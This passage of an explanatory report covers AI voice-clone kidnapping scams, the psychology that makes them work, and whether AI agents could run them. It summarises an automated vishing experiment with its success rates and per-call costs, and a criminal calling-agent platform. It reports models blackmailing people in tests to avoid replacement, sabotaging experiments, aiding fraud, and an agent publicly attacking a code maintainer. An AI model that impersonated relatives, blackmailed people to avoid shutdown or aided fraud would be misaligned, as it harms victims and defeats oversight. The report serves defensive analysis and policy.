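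This is the most direct evidence for the theory, but it is weaker than it looks. The main analysis left out the more than 40% of players in the two emotional groups who hadn't reacted to the game as intended, and anyone in the calm group whose arousal had not stayed low. When the researchers included everyone, the effect shrank. The exclusions left the emotional groups with a larger share of people whose moods change easily, and such people may be easier to sell to in any state. However, the researchers found no differences between those who reacted as intended and those who didn't in anything they had measured beforehand, such as memory and attitudes to financial risk.

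Age also matters less than early publicity suggested. Stanford University's *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions* reported that the effect appeared in older adults but not in younger ones when the groups were examined separately. The published paper found no reliable difference between the groups, and an effect can be statistically significant in one group but not in another even when the two don't really differ. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* describes a study of emotional pleas, some made by murderers who were lying. Older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, but both age groups donated about $31 to the lying murderers.

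Losing a game to the sound of a buzzer probably produces frustration rather than fear, and the two may affect judgement differently. Kircanski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which anger made people more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them, while fear had the opposite effects. Fear might therefore protect people from a bogus investment, where the cautious choice is to keep the money, but during a fake kidnapping, paying looks like the cautious choice. Moral elevation, the warm feeling that comes from witnessing an act of great goodness, may help people resist scams. In four studies reported in *Above the Scam* (2022), people who felt it were less likely to comply with suspicious requests.

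### Experiments on stress

Research on acute stress gives the theory little general support. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier experiments in which people chose between a small sum soon and a larger one later, such as €20 now or €40 in a month. Several individual studies had found that stress makes people favour the immediate money, but the combined results showed no effect.

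Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) also found that stress did not change how people gambled, in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*. On each of two days, 120 participants either held a hand or forearm in icy water (a cold pressor test) or did a harmless alternative, then made choices about money that involved risk.

Other results disagree. Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014), in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, tested 75 young adults, 55 of whom were put under stress. Stress changed their choices when they knew the odds of a lottery, but not their dislike of unknown odds. Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013), in *Stress effects on framed decisions*, found that the effect of stress depended on whether people were deciding about gains or losses. The studies cited in *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* conflict even more.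 Some found that stress made men bolder and women more cautious, some that it made everyone more cautious, and others found no change. According to *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, stress can weaken control over thinking but can also sharpen attention.

These results count against the popular belief that stress makes people generally reckless or impatient. They are weaker evidence against Loewenstein, who expected hunger to make people impatient for food but not to change their choices about money. None of these experiments let participants buy relief, since choosing €20 now did not warm a cold hand. A scam caller, however, presents payment as the way to end the fear.

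### Distraction and warnings

A parent on one of these calls also has a lot to do, and Gohsen and colleagues tested whether being busy makes a cloned voice harder to detect. Their 30 participants, aged 20 to 36, judged real and cloned clips of four newsreaders. In one condition, they also watched a digit that changed every 0.8 seconds and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

Average accuracy was 68% without the digits and 66% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. When the same people judged clips played with news footage, accuracy rose to 75%. The researchers suggest that having something else to look at may help some people concentrate.

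This result seems to count against the idea that a busy mind misses fakes, but the digit task was easy. Only 11 of the 30 participants found judging the voices harder with the digits than without them. Participants also differed more in how well they spotted the clones when they had the extra task, so some may have done worse while others improved. Driving to a wire-transfer counter while taking orders from a stranger is much more demanding than watching for the digit 3. The participants also knew they had to judge the voices, whereas a frightened parent may never think to do so.

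The best evidence on people warned in advance comes from Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*. They told students at the University of California, Irvine, that a scam call would come within three months, then had live callers pose as campus office staff. Some callers invented a problem, such as a request to drop the student from every course. Of the 186 students who answered, 58 (31%) gave callers what they asked for.

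The students were far more careful with information they considered sensitive:

| Information requested | Students asked | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 44 | 33 |
| Postal address | 33 | 17 |
| Driver's licence number | 17 | 0 |
| Social Security number | 58 | 1 |

A warning did not make students recognise every scam, but nearly all refused when the downside of complying was obvious. This is encouraging, although students who refused risked at most some trouble with the registrar. Students called two to three months after the warning complied about as often as those called sooner (32% and 30%). However, the FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* lists two of the field's main problems as people forgetting prevention messages and believing that scams happen only to others.

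Harris and colleagues needed their students' consent, so they couldn't test people who had no warning, and they had to reveal the deception as soon as each call ended. No ethics board would let researchers convince a mother that her daughter is about to be killed. Consent would also spoil the experiment, because a mother who has agreed to take part has a reason to think the call is fake. So nobody knows how far the effects of rigged games and icy water extend to real terror. The effect could be much stronger, and it could also differ in kind, since Loewenstein notes that extreme fear can cause panic or freezing, while the victims in these cases carried out complicated instructions for minutes or hours.

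Researchers could study fear during real scam calls without staging any themselves. Some victims wear watches that record their heart rate, and with their permission, researchers could match those records to the stages of the call. This would show when fear rose and whether it had begun to fade before the victim thought to check who was calling, but not what the victim was thinking.

### What a loved one's voice adds

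Loewenstein cites research showing that more vivid and detailed mental images produce stronger emotions. A caller who only says that he is holding someone's daughter leaves the parent to imagine the danger. A few seconds of sobbing in the daughter's voice make the danger vivid and also seem to prove that the caller is telling the truth.

Kimberly Hyun, the marketing professor who recommends code words, says in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) that people are more likely to trust and comply with a voice that resembles their own. Her team compared the voices of entrepreneurs and investors in pitches on the television show *Shark Tank* and found that similarity of timbre mattered even after allowing for gender and pitch. She says it matters most when listeners have no other way to evaluate what they hear, which is the position of a parent on the phone with a stranger.

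In the last of five experiments in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) similarly found that people rated strangers' voices as more likable and trustworthy when software scored those voices as similar to the listener's own. Average-sounding voices had no such advantage. The software used the same cosine score that engineers use for clones, which correlated only moderately with human opinion in the first experiment (typically 0.37).

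Both studies concern strangers who sound like the listener, and Jaggy and colleagues used no cloned voices. A daughter may sound somewhat like her mother, but that is surely a minor reason for the mother to believe her. The mother trusts the voice because she thinks it belongs to someone she has known for decades.

Parents' voices also have measurable physical effects on children. *Oxytocin*, a review of research on that hormone, describes an experiment in which children went through a stressful social situation. Those who could see or hear their mothers had more oxytocin, which is involved in bonding, and less of the stress hormone cortisol than children who had no contact. *Maternal speech decreases pain scores and increases oxytocin levels in preterm infants* (Filippa, Monaci and colleagues, 2021) found that a mother's live voice eased the pain of 20 premature babies during medical procedures.

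In a scam call the parent hears the child, and there is less evidence about how parents respond to a child's voice. *Pain, Parental Involvement, and Oxytocin in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, another review, cites recordings from mice in which pups' calls activated the auditory cortex of mothers, but not of females that had never been exposed to such calls. It's plausible that a human parent also responds to a child's cry before thinking about it. But a mouse pup's call is very different from an adult child's voice on the telephone, and these studies didn't test whether a strong bodily response makes a listener worse at recognising an impostor.

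### How each tactic prevents a check

Britain's former consumer regulator, the OFT, found that scams rely most consistently on appeals to authority and on "visceral triggers". The fake lawyer provides the authority, and the sobbing is the visceral trigger. The caller then has to keep the parent from testing the story.

Kircanski and colleagues advise people to postpone financial decisions until they are calm, but a caller who demands money within the hour makes that feel impossible. Loewenstein noticed that con artists and high-pressure salespeople insist on immediate action, presumably because they know strong feelings fade. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* also lists urgency as a regular feature of online fraud.

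A parent who obeys the order to tell nobody can't get a second opinion from someone who hasn't heard the crying. A neighbour, for example, could ask why a drug cartel wants its ransom sent through a money-transfer counter. Secrecy also keeps the parent from telling the story aloud, which might be enough to make her notice how strange it is.

Keeping the parent on the line stops her from ringing the child and denies her a quiet moment like the one in which Gary Schildhorn finally began to doubt his caller. It also lets the caller renew the fear whenever it weakens, for instance by letting the parent hear the voice again, as Del Mastro did. The theory predicts that fear will fade with time, but it may not fade while the caller keeps renewing it.

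A caller can threaten consequences if a parent tries to check the story. Even a parent who suspects a trick and knows exactly how to find out may then not dare to.

Small tasks distract victims from asking whether the kidnapping is real, a question that would end the scam. A mother who is looking for a particular shop, withdrawing cash and filling in a form can do each task correctly without asking whether anyone has taken her daughter. Splitting the ransom into several payments has a similar effect, because each new demand looks small beside what she has already paid. This matches the pattern Langenderfer and Shimp described, in which victims attend to the transaction and neglect the reasons for it.

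No experiment has tested these tactics separately to find out which does the most damage. If Loewenstein is right, the best defence doesn't depend on resolve during the call. He gives the example of people who put the alarm clock across the room because they know they won't want to get up. Choosing a relative in advance to do the checking is the same kind of precaution.

### Why paying can be reasonable

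A parent who pays hasn't necessarily stopped thinking. Suppose she would value her daughter's life at $10 million if someone forced her to name a figure, and that paying would raise her daughter's chance of surviving a real kidnapping by 50 percentage points. A $5,000 ransom is then worth paying if the chance *p* that the kidnapping is real satisfies

*p* × 0.5 × $10,000,000 > $5,000

which is true whenever *p* is above 1 in 1,000. She could think the call is almost certainly fake and still be right to prefer paying to refusing.

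But she has a third option, which is to check first and pay only if the story is true. Checking saves the ransom when the call is a scam. When the kidnapping is real, defying the caller adds some risk *c* that he will kill her daughter. Checking first is the better choice if

(1 − *p*) × $5,000 > *p* × *c* × $10,000,000

The answer now depends heavily on *p*, which depends on what she thinks a familiar voice proves. Suppose that before hearing the voice she thinks the chance of a real kidnapping is 1 in 1,000, and that she would certainly recognise her daughter's voice if the kidnapping were real.

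| Share of scammers she thinks could produce that voice | Chance the kidnapping is real | Check first if the added risk of death is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.2% | 1 in 4 |

A mother who has never heard of voice cloning is in the first row. She can reason well, conclude that her daughter is almost certainly in danger, and decide that even a tiny risk from checking is too much. A mother who knows how easily software copies voices is in the second row and should check, even though the threat is just as frightening. A warning can't keep her calm, but its most useful effect may be to teach her, before any fear begins, that a familiar voice is weaker evidence than it seems.

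Some evidence suggests that people weigh up scams in this way. *Call to Claim your Prize* reports that the benefits and risks people saw in a fake prize offer drove their intention to respond, whatever persuasion tactics the offer used. This suggests that raw emotion matters less than Loewenstein's theory implies, although a prize letter arouses nothing like the fear of losing a child.

Weighing the risks doesn't fully explain victims' behaviour either. Silently sending a text or writing a note adds very little risk, so a parent who knows about cloning should do it at once. If she doesn't, she probably hasn't thought of it, as the visceral theory predicts. Interviewers could test the two explanations by asking victims whether they rejected a silent check as too dangerous or never thought of it.

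### After the call

The harm continues after the parent learns that the child is safe. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Malek Ash, 2026) reports that in a Gallup survey of American adults, 73% of those in households affected by a scam in 2025 said it had harmed their mental health or wellbeing. The effect was very negative for 28% and moderately negative for 45%. Even when someone else in the household was the main victim, 65% reported harm to themselves.

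Fewer people, about 46%, said the scam had caused their household moderate or severe financial hardship, so much of the distress can't come from financial ruin. The survey covers every kind of scam, from fake shops to fake romances, so it doesn't show how a false kidnapping compares. Few other scams make the victim believe for hours that a child may die, which could leave worse effects than the average scam.

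Some victims become more guarded afterwards and avoid unfamiliar businesses. *Call to Claim your Prize* cites research linking mass-marketing scams to depression and suicide.

Loewenstein's theory may help explain why victims blame themselves. He proposed that people gradually forget how strongly a past feeling drove them, so their actions at the time come to seem baffling. A mother who looks back a month later remembers the wire transfers more clearly than the fear, and can't understand why she didn't phone her daughter. Relatives who ask her the same question never felt the fear, so they are even more likely to underestimate it.

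## Whether AI agents can make these calls themselves

It apparently took two men to keep Deborah Del Mastro frightened for five and a half hours. A gang that could hand their work to software might call many more families. The obvious software for this is an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as a telephone line. The evidence about agents covers three situations that are easy to confuse.

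In a voice-only scam, a criminal uses AI to produce the relative's voice and does the rest himself. In an automated scam, he has an AI agent hold the whole conversation. In unprompted impersonation, an agent with an ordinary goal, such as collecting an overdue payment, poses as someone's relative without being told to. A person may still have run a call that used a cloned voice, and an agent that impersonates a relative on a scammer's instructions won't necessarily do so unprompted.

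### Criminals who use AI only for the voice

The suspected clones in the calls described so far all belong in this category, as does a more recent case from Washington state. In March 2026 Mark Young reportedly wired $13,000 to a caller who claimed to have kidnapped his daughter. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1482*, the caller kept him on the phone for about 30 hours and was trying to get another $17,000 when a bank manager and the police confirmed that she was safe. The entry describes the daughter's voice as "purportedly" AI-generated, but nothing in it suggests that software held the conversation.

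Criminals also use AI to help them decide what to say. At a security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated software that drafts a scammer's replies and can clone voices, according to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026). Huber said such tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate it. Many of these workers are trafficking victims held in compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar. A gang that pays its callers almost nothing would save little by replacing them, which may be one reason people still make the calls.

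### Agents that hold the whole conversation

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on automated scam calls. The researchers built a system called ViKing from commercial services. It transcribes what the person on the phone says, has a language model write a reply, and reads the reply aloud in a stock voice.

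The researchers recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls. In one of them, the caller tried to get confidential information: the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's login details or the secretary's Social Security number, all fictitious. The participants didn't know that the callers were software or which one was malicious.

The caller got the confidential information from 124 of the 240 people (52%). The share fell as the instructions became more explicit, but a third of the group given the strongest warning still disclosed it. The two middle figures come from the paper's counts of failed calls.

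| Instructions to participants | Disclosed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 (38%) |
| Be careful, because phone scammers have already tricked the company | 20 (33%) |

Role-playing probably inflated these figures. Even in the most strongly warned group, 8 of the 20 people asked for the Social Security number gave it away, but the number was made up. In the experiment by Harris and colleagues, almost none of the students gave callers their real Social Security numbers. Figueiredo and colleagues also didn't test human callers, so their results don't show whether software is as persuasive as a person. ViKing never posed as a relative or asked for money.

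After learning that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had noticed this at once or after a few exchanges, though some may only have thought so in hindsight. A secretary might still answer an automated caller's questions, since legitimate businesses use such callers too, but a mother who noticed that an AI was imitating her sobbing daughter would presumably hang up. An agent playing a relative would therefore have to sound much more human than ViKing did.

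Some of ViKing's flaws are easy to fix. It often took about two seconds to reply and interrupted people who paused while spelling something out. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that works directly with sound, gives an average response time of 0.32 seconds, similar to a person's. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (May 2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had rung her about property, wasn't a person.

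The calls were cheap even in 2024. An average attempt to get confidential information lasted under two minutes and cost 38.5 cents. Dividing by the success rate gives the cost of each success:

$0.385 / 0.77 = $0.50 for the least warned group

$0.385 / 0.33 ≈ $1.16 for the most warned

At the same rate per minute, the software for a call as long as Del Mastro's would cost about $70. A scammer who took $5,400 could afford dozens of failed calls of that length for every success, not counting the cost of finding targets and collecting the money.

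Automation would also make a gang easier to notice, because thousands of calls from one customer are the kind of traffic that American carriers must already try to stop.

Criminals can now buy a system that does much of what ViKing did. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a platform on sale for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. It emails fake security alerts, and when the recipient rings the number in the message, either a person or an AI agent answers. The agent pretends to help secure the account and asks for a six-digit verification code. A screenshot of the platform's dashboard shows 243 interactions, but Abnormal AI, which sells email security, doesn't report how many people lost money.

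ATHR is good evidence that criminals have automated some scam calls, but it doesn't show that they have automated family-emergency calls. Its victims call what they believe is a company and expect to speak to support staff they have never met. Bhatti and colleagues also cite research in which an agent sustained a scam conversation over many turns despite its model's safeguards. No well-documented family-emergency scam appears to have used an agent for the whole call. But the relative usually says little, so an agent would mainly have to play the kidnapper or the lawyer, whose voice the parent wouldn't know.

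### A voice that nobody asked for

An AI model can imitate someone's voice without being told to. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI observed rare instances in which the model unexpectedly spoke in a voice like the user's, which OpenAI calls "unauthorized voice generation". GPT-4o handles speech and text in a single neural network, so the user's voice is part of the input it uses to produce a reply.

OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices made with actors. It also added a separate program that checks the sound as the model produces it and stops the output if the speaker doesn't match the chosen voice. In OpenAI's internal tests, this program caught every "meaningful" departure from that voice, and 96% of its alarms in English and 95% in other languages were correct. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), an outside evaluation, also reports that the model avoids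 reproducing speech in other voices.

The precision figure depends on the share of bad clips in the test, which OpenAI doesn't give. If half the clips were bad, a precision of 96% would mean the program wrongly stopped about 4% of the good ones. Nearly all its alarms would then be false in ordinary use, where the fault is rare. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, because the user can start again.

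GPT-4o imitated the user's voice by accident, not to impersonate the user or deceive a relative. The same fault could matter more in an assistant that makes calls. If a daughter gave it spoken instructions and it then called her mother, the daughter's voice might still be part of its input. If the assistant slipped into that voice, it could mislead the mother even if nobody, including the developer, had intended it.

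### Threats in simulated tests

Unprompted impersonation would also require an agent to deceive someone in pursuit of its goal. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents would do this using a relative's identity, but in 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested whether models would use personal threats. It put 16 models from several developers into invented workplaces. In one scenario, a model facing replacement could threaten to expose an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

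These scenarios were deliberately extreme, and the percentages don't estimate how often models threaten people in ordinary use. Still, the grading standard for blackmail can be fairly demanding. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which uses a test of this kind, counts a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the person and implies that it will reveal the secret unless they comply.

Anthropic's newer models do much better. The Jerusalem Post reports that they have had perfect scores since Claude Haiku 4.5. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, so those two scores are weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere. Anthropic didn't train its later models on those scenarios, so their scores are more informative.

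Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats. In the unfamiliar role of an agent, the models seem to have fallen back on patterns from their original training text, including science fiction about rogue AIs. Training an older model on examples of an AI behaving well reduced its rate of misconduct across three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behavior, the rate fell to about 3%.

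Chat training may not cover phone calls either. The researchers also found more misconduct when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and businesses routinely give their phone agents human names, like the estate agent's "Daniel". Developers should therefore test the agent that will make the calls, with its persona and tools, rather than rely on the chatbot's results.

The most recent tests covered other kinds of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations with models from six companies in which some agents secretly changed code, helped with fraud, mislabelled transcripts or coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one, and ten other models never did.

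In the fraud simulation, GPT-5.5 worked for a fictional company founder. It sent investors a misleading notice and deleted the record of a suspicious payment, but refused to forge board approval for it. In another run, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. A scammer's agent could similarly complete small, innocent-looking tasks but refuse the one that makes the crime obvious.

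Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would provoke failures, so they caution against reading the rates as a ranking of models. The models may also have recognised the scenarios as tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned this possibility in 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario.

### Has an agent ever impersonated a relative unprompted?

There appears to be no publicly known real-world case of an AI agent making one of these calls itself. People ran the scams described in this report, including Young's call, and GPT-4o imitated its users' voices during testing.

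In the nearest real incident, an AI agent pressured a stranger. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real-world case of the behaviour in its tests, according to the summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Lynch and colleagues now point to an agent called MJ Rathbun. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts, rejected the agent's code, and it published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It didn't impersonate anyone or use the phone, but it targeted a particular person to get its way.

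When participants asked ViKing unexpected questions, it invented a name for the chief executive, a history of meetings with him and an email address for itself. This shows how readily a language model can add convincing details to a false identity, although ViKing's instructions had given it that identity, so the impersonation was not unprompted.

Researchers could test whether agents impersonate relatives unprompted by giving them ordinary goals, such as persuading someone to return a call, in simulated conversations where posing as a relative would help. If an agent never did so in 3,000 independent conversations, the researchers could be 95% confident that its rate in that setting was below about 1 in 1,000. The result would apply to real calls only if the agent behaved the same way outside the test.

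### Rules for calling agents

A company that develops or operates calling agents could adopt six rules. These rules would work only on services that enforce them, and a criminal running an open-weight model could ignore them all.

| Rule | Voice-only scam | Automated scam | Unprompted impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only fixed, approved voices | Stops cloning on that service | Stops a cloned relative, but not a fake lawyer | Stops the imitation, but not a false name |
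| Check outgoing audio | Stops unapproved voices on that service | Stops unapproved voices | Stops accidental imitation too |
| Disclose that the caller is an AI | Does not stop it | Stops an agent from passing as human | Stops an agent from passing as human |
| Never claim to be a named private person | Does not stop it | Stops a false relative | Stops a false relative |
| Get human approval for calls to strangers | Does not stop it | Does not stop it, because the scammer can approve | Stops it if the person notices the problem |
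| Keep call records | Does not stop it | Helps investigators afterwards | Helps the operator find and fix the fault |

Fixed voices and audio checks work well together, because comparing each voice with a short list is much easier than deciding whether an unknown voice belongs to somebody's daughter. Limiting callers to fixed voices disadvantages people with a good reason to use their own, such as someone with motor neurone disease, so a service would need an exception for speakers whose consent it has verified.

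The telephone service itself should play a message disclosing that the caller is an AI, since an agent that has begun to deceive someone may leave it out. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's telephone version of ChatGPT opened with "Hi, I'm ChatGPT, an AI assistant" when it launched. Even after such a disclosure, a parent might believe an AI that falsely claimed to be calling on behalf of a police station.

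Software could enforce the rule against posing as a private person by transcribing the agent's speech and stopping it from saying "Mom, it's me". OpenAI already screens transcripts of GPT-4o's speech for some kinds of harmful content. The rule would inconvenience some honest customers. In Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025), a journalist made an agent of herself to haggle over her bill. The agent could have done the same job by introducing itself as her assistant, if the company was willing to deal with one.

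An agent should need approval before it calls a stranger, and also before it asks anyone for money or reports an emergency. A mother is usually in her daughter's contacts, so a rule that covered only strangers would miss the call that could frighten the mother most. The person approving should see the number, the purpose of the call and the identity the agent will give. Requests should also be few enough to read properly, because an employee who has to approve 200 calls an hour will soon stop reading them.

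Transcripts and recordings of calls could supply the evidence that nearly every suspected cloning case lacks. ATHR keeps both for its criminal customers, so police who seized its servers might learn exactly what the agents said. Honest services should tell people that they keep such records and delete them after a limited time.

### What the companies require

Company policies in 2026 cover much of this list, but they often leave enforcement to the customer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers who create voices from written descriptions must not reproduce a real person's voice without express consent. They must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not deliberately remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin, and must hold their own users to the same rules. Inworld AI, a voice company, also requires clear and prominent disclosure that the speaker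 is an AI.

The companies differ more in how they check consent. Speechify requires a recorded statement, while ElevenLabs asks only for a simple confirmation for instant clones. OpenAI uses software to confine GPT-4o to its preset voices, but its consent rule for voices made from descriptions is a contractual promise, which a scammer can break more easily than he can get past a working audio check.

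OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as of November 2025, ban fraud, scams and impersonation. The ban covers automated family-emergency scams, so the company has grounds to close any account it discovers being used for them.

OpenAI's terms make users responsible for what their agents do and for supervising them, which includes setting limits and reviewing their communications. The terms don't specifically require approval before an agent phones a stranger. Some of OpenAI's products have asked for approval before important actions. In 2025, its web-browsing agent Operator was supposed to ask before sending an email or placing an order, according to Futurism.

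OpenAI's Presence service, introduced in July 2026, gives businesses tighter controls over agents that handle tasks such as billing problems. The business decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. According to OpenAI's help pages, the controls can also include session records and a history of the agent's actions. These controls suit an honest business worried about its agent's mistakes, but OpenAI would have to detect the fraud itself if the business using Presence were run by scammers.
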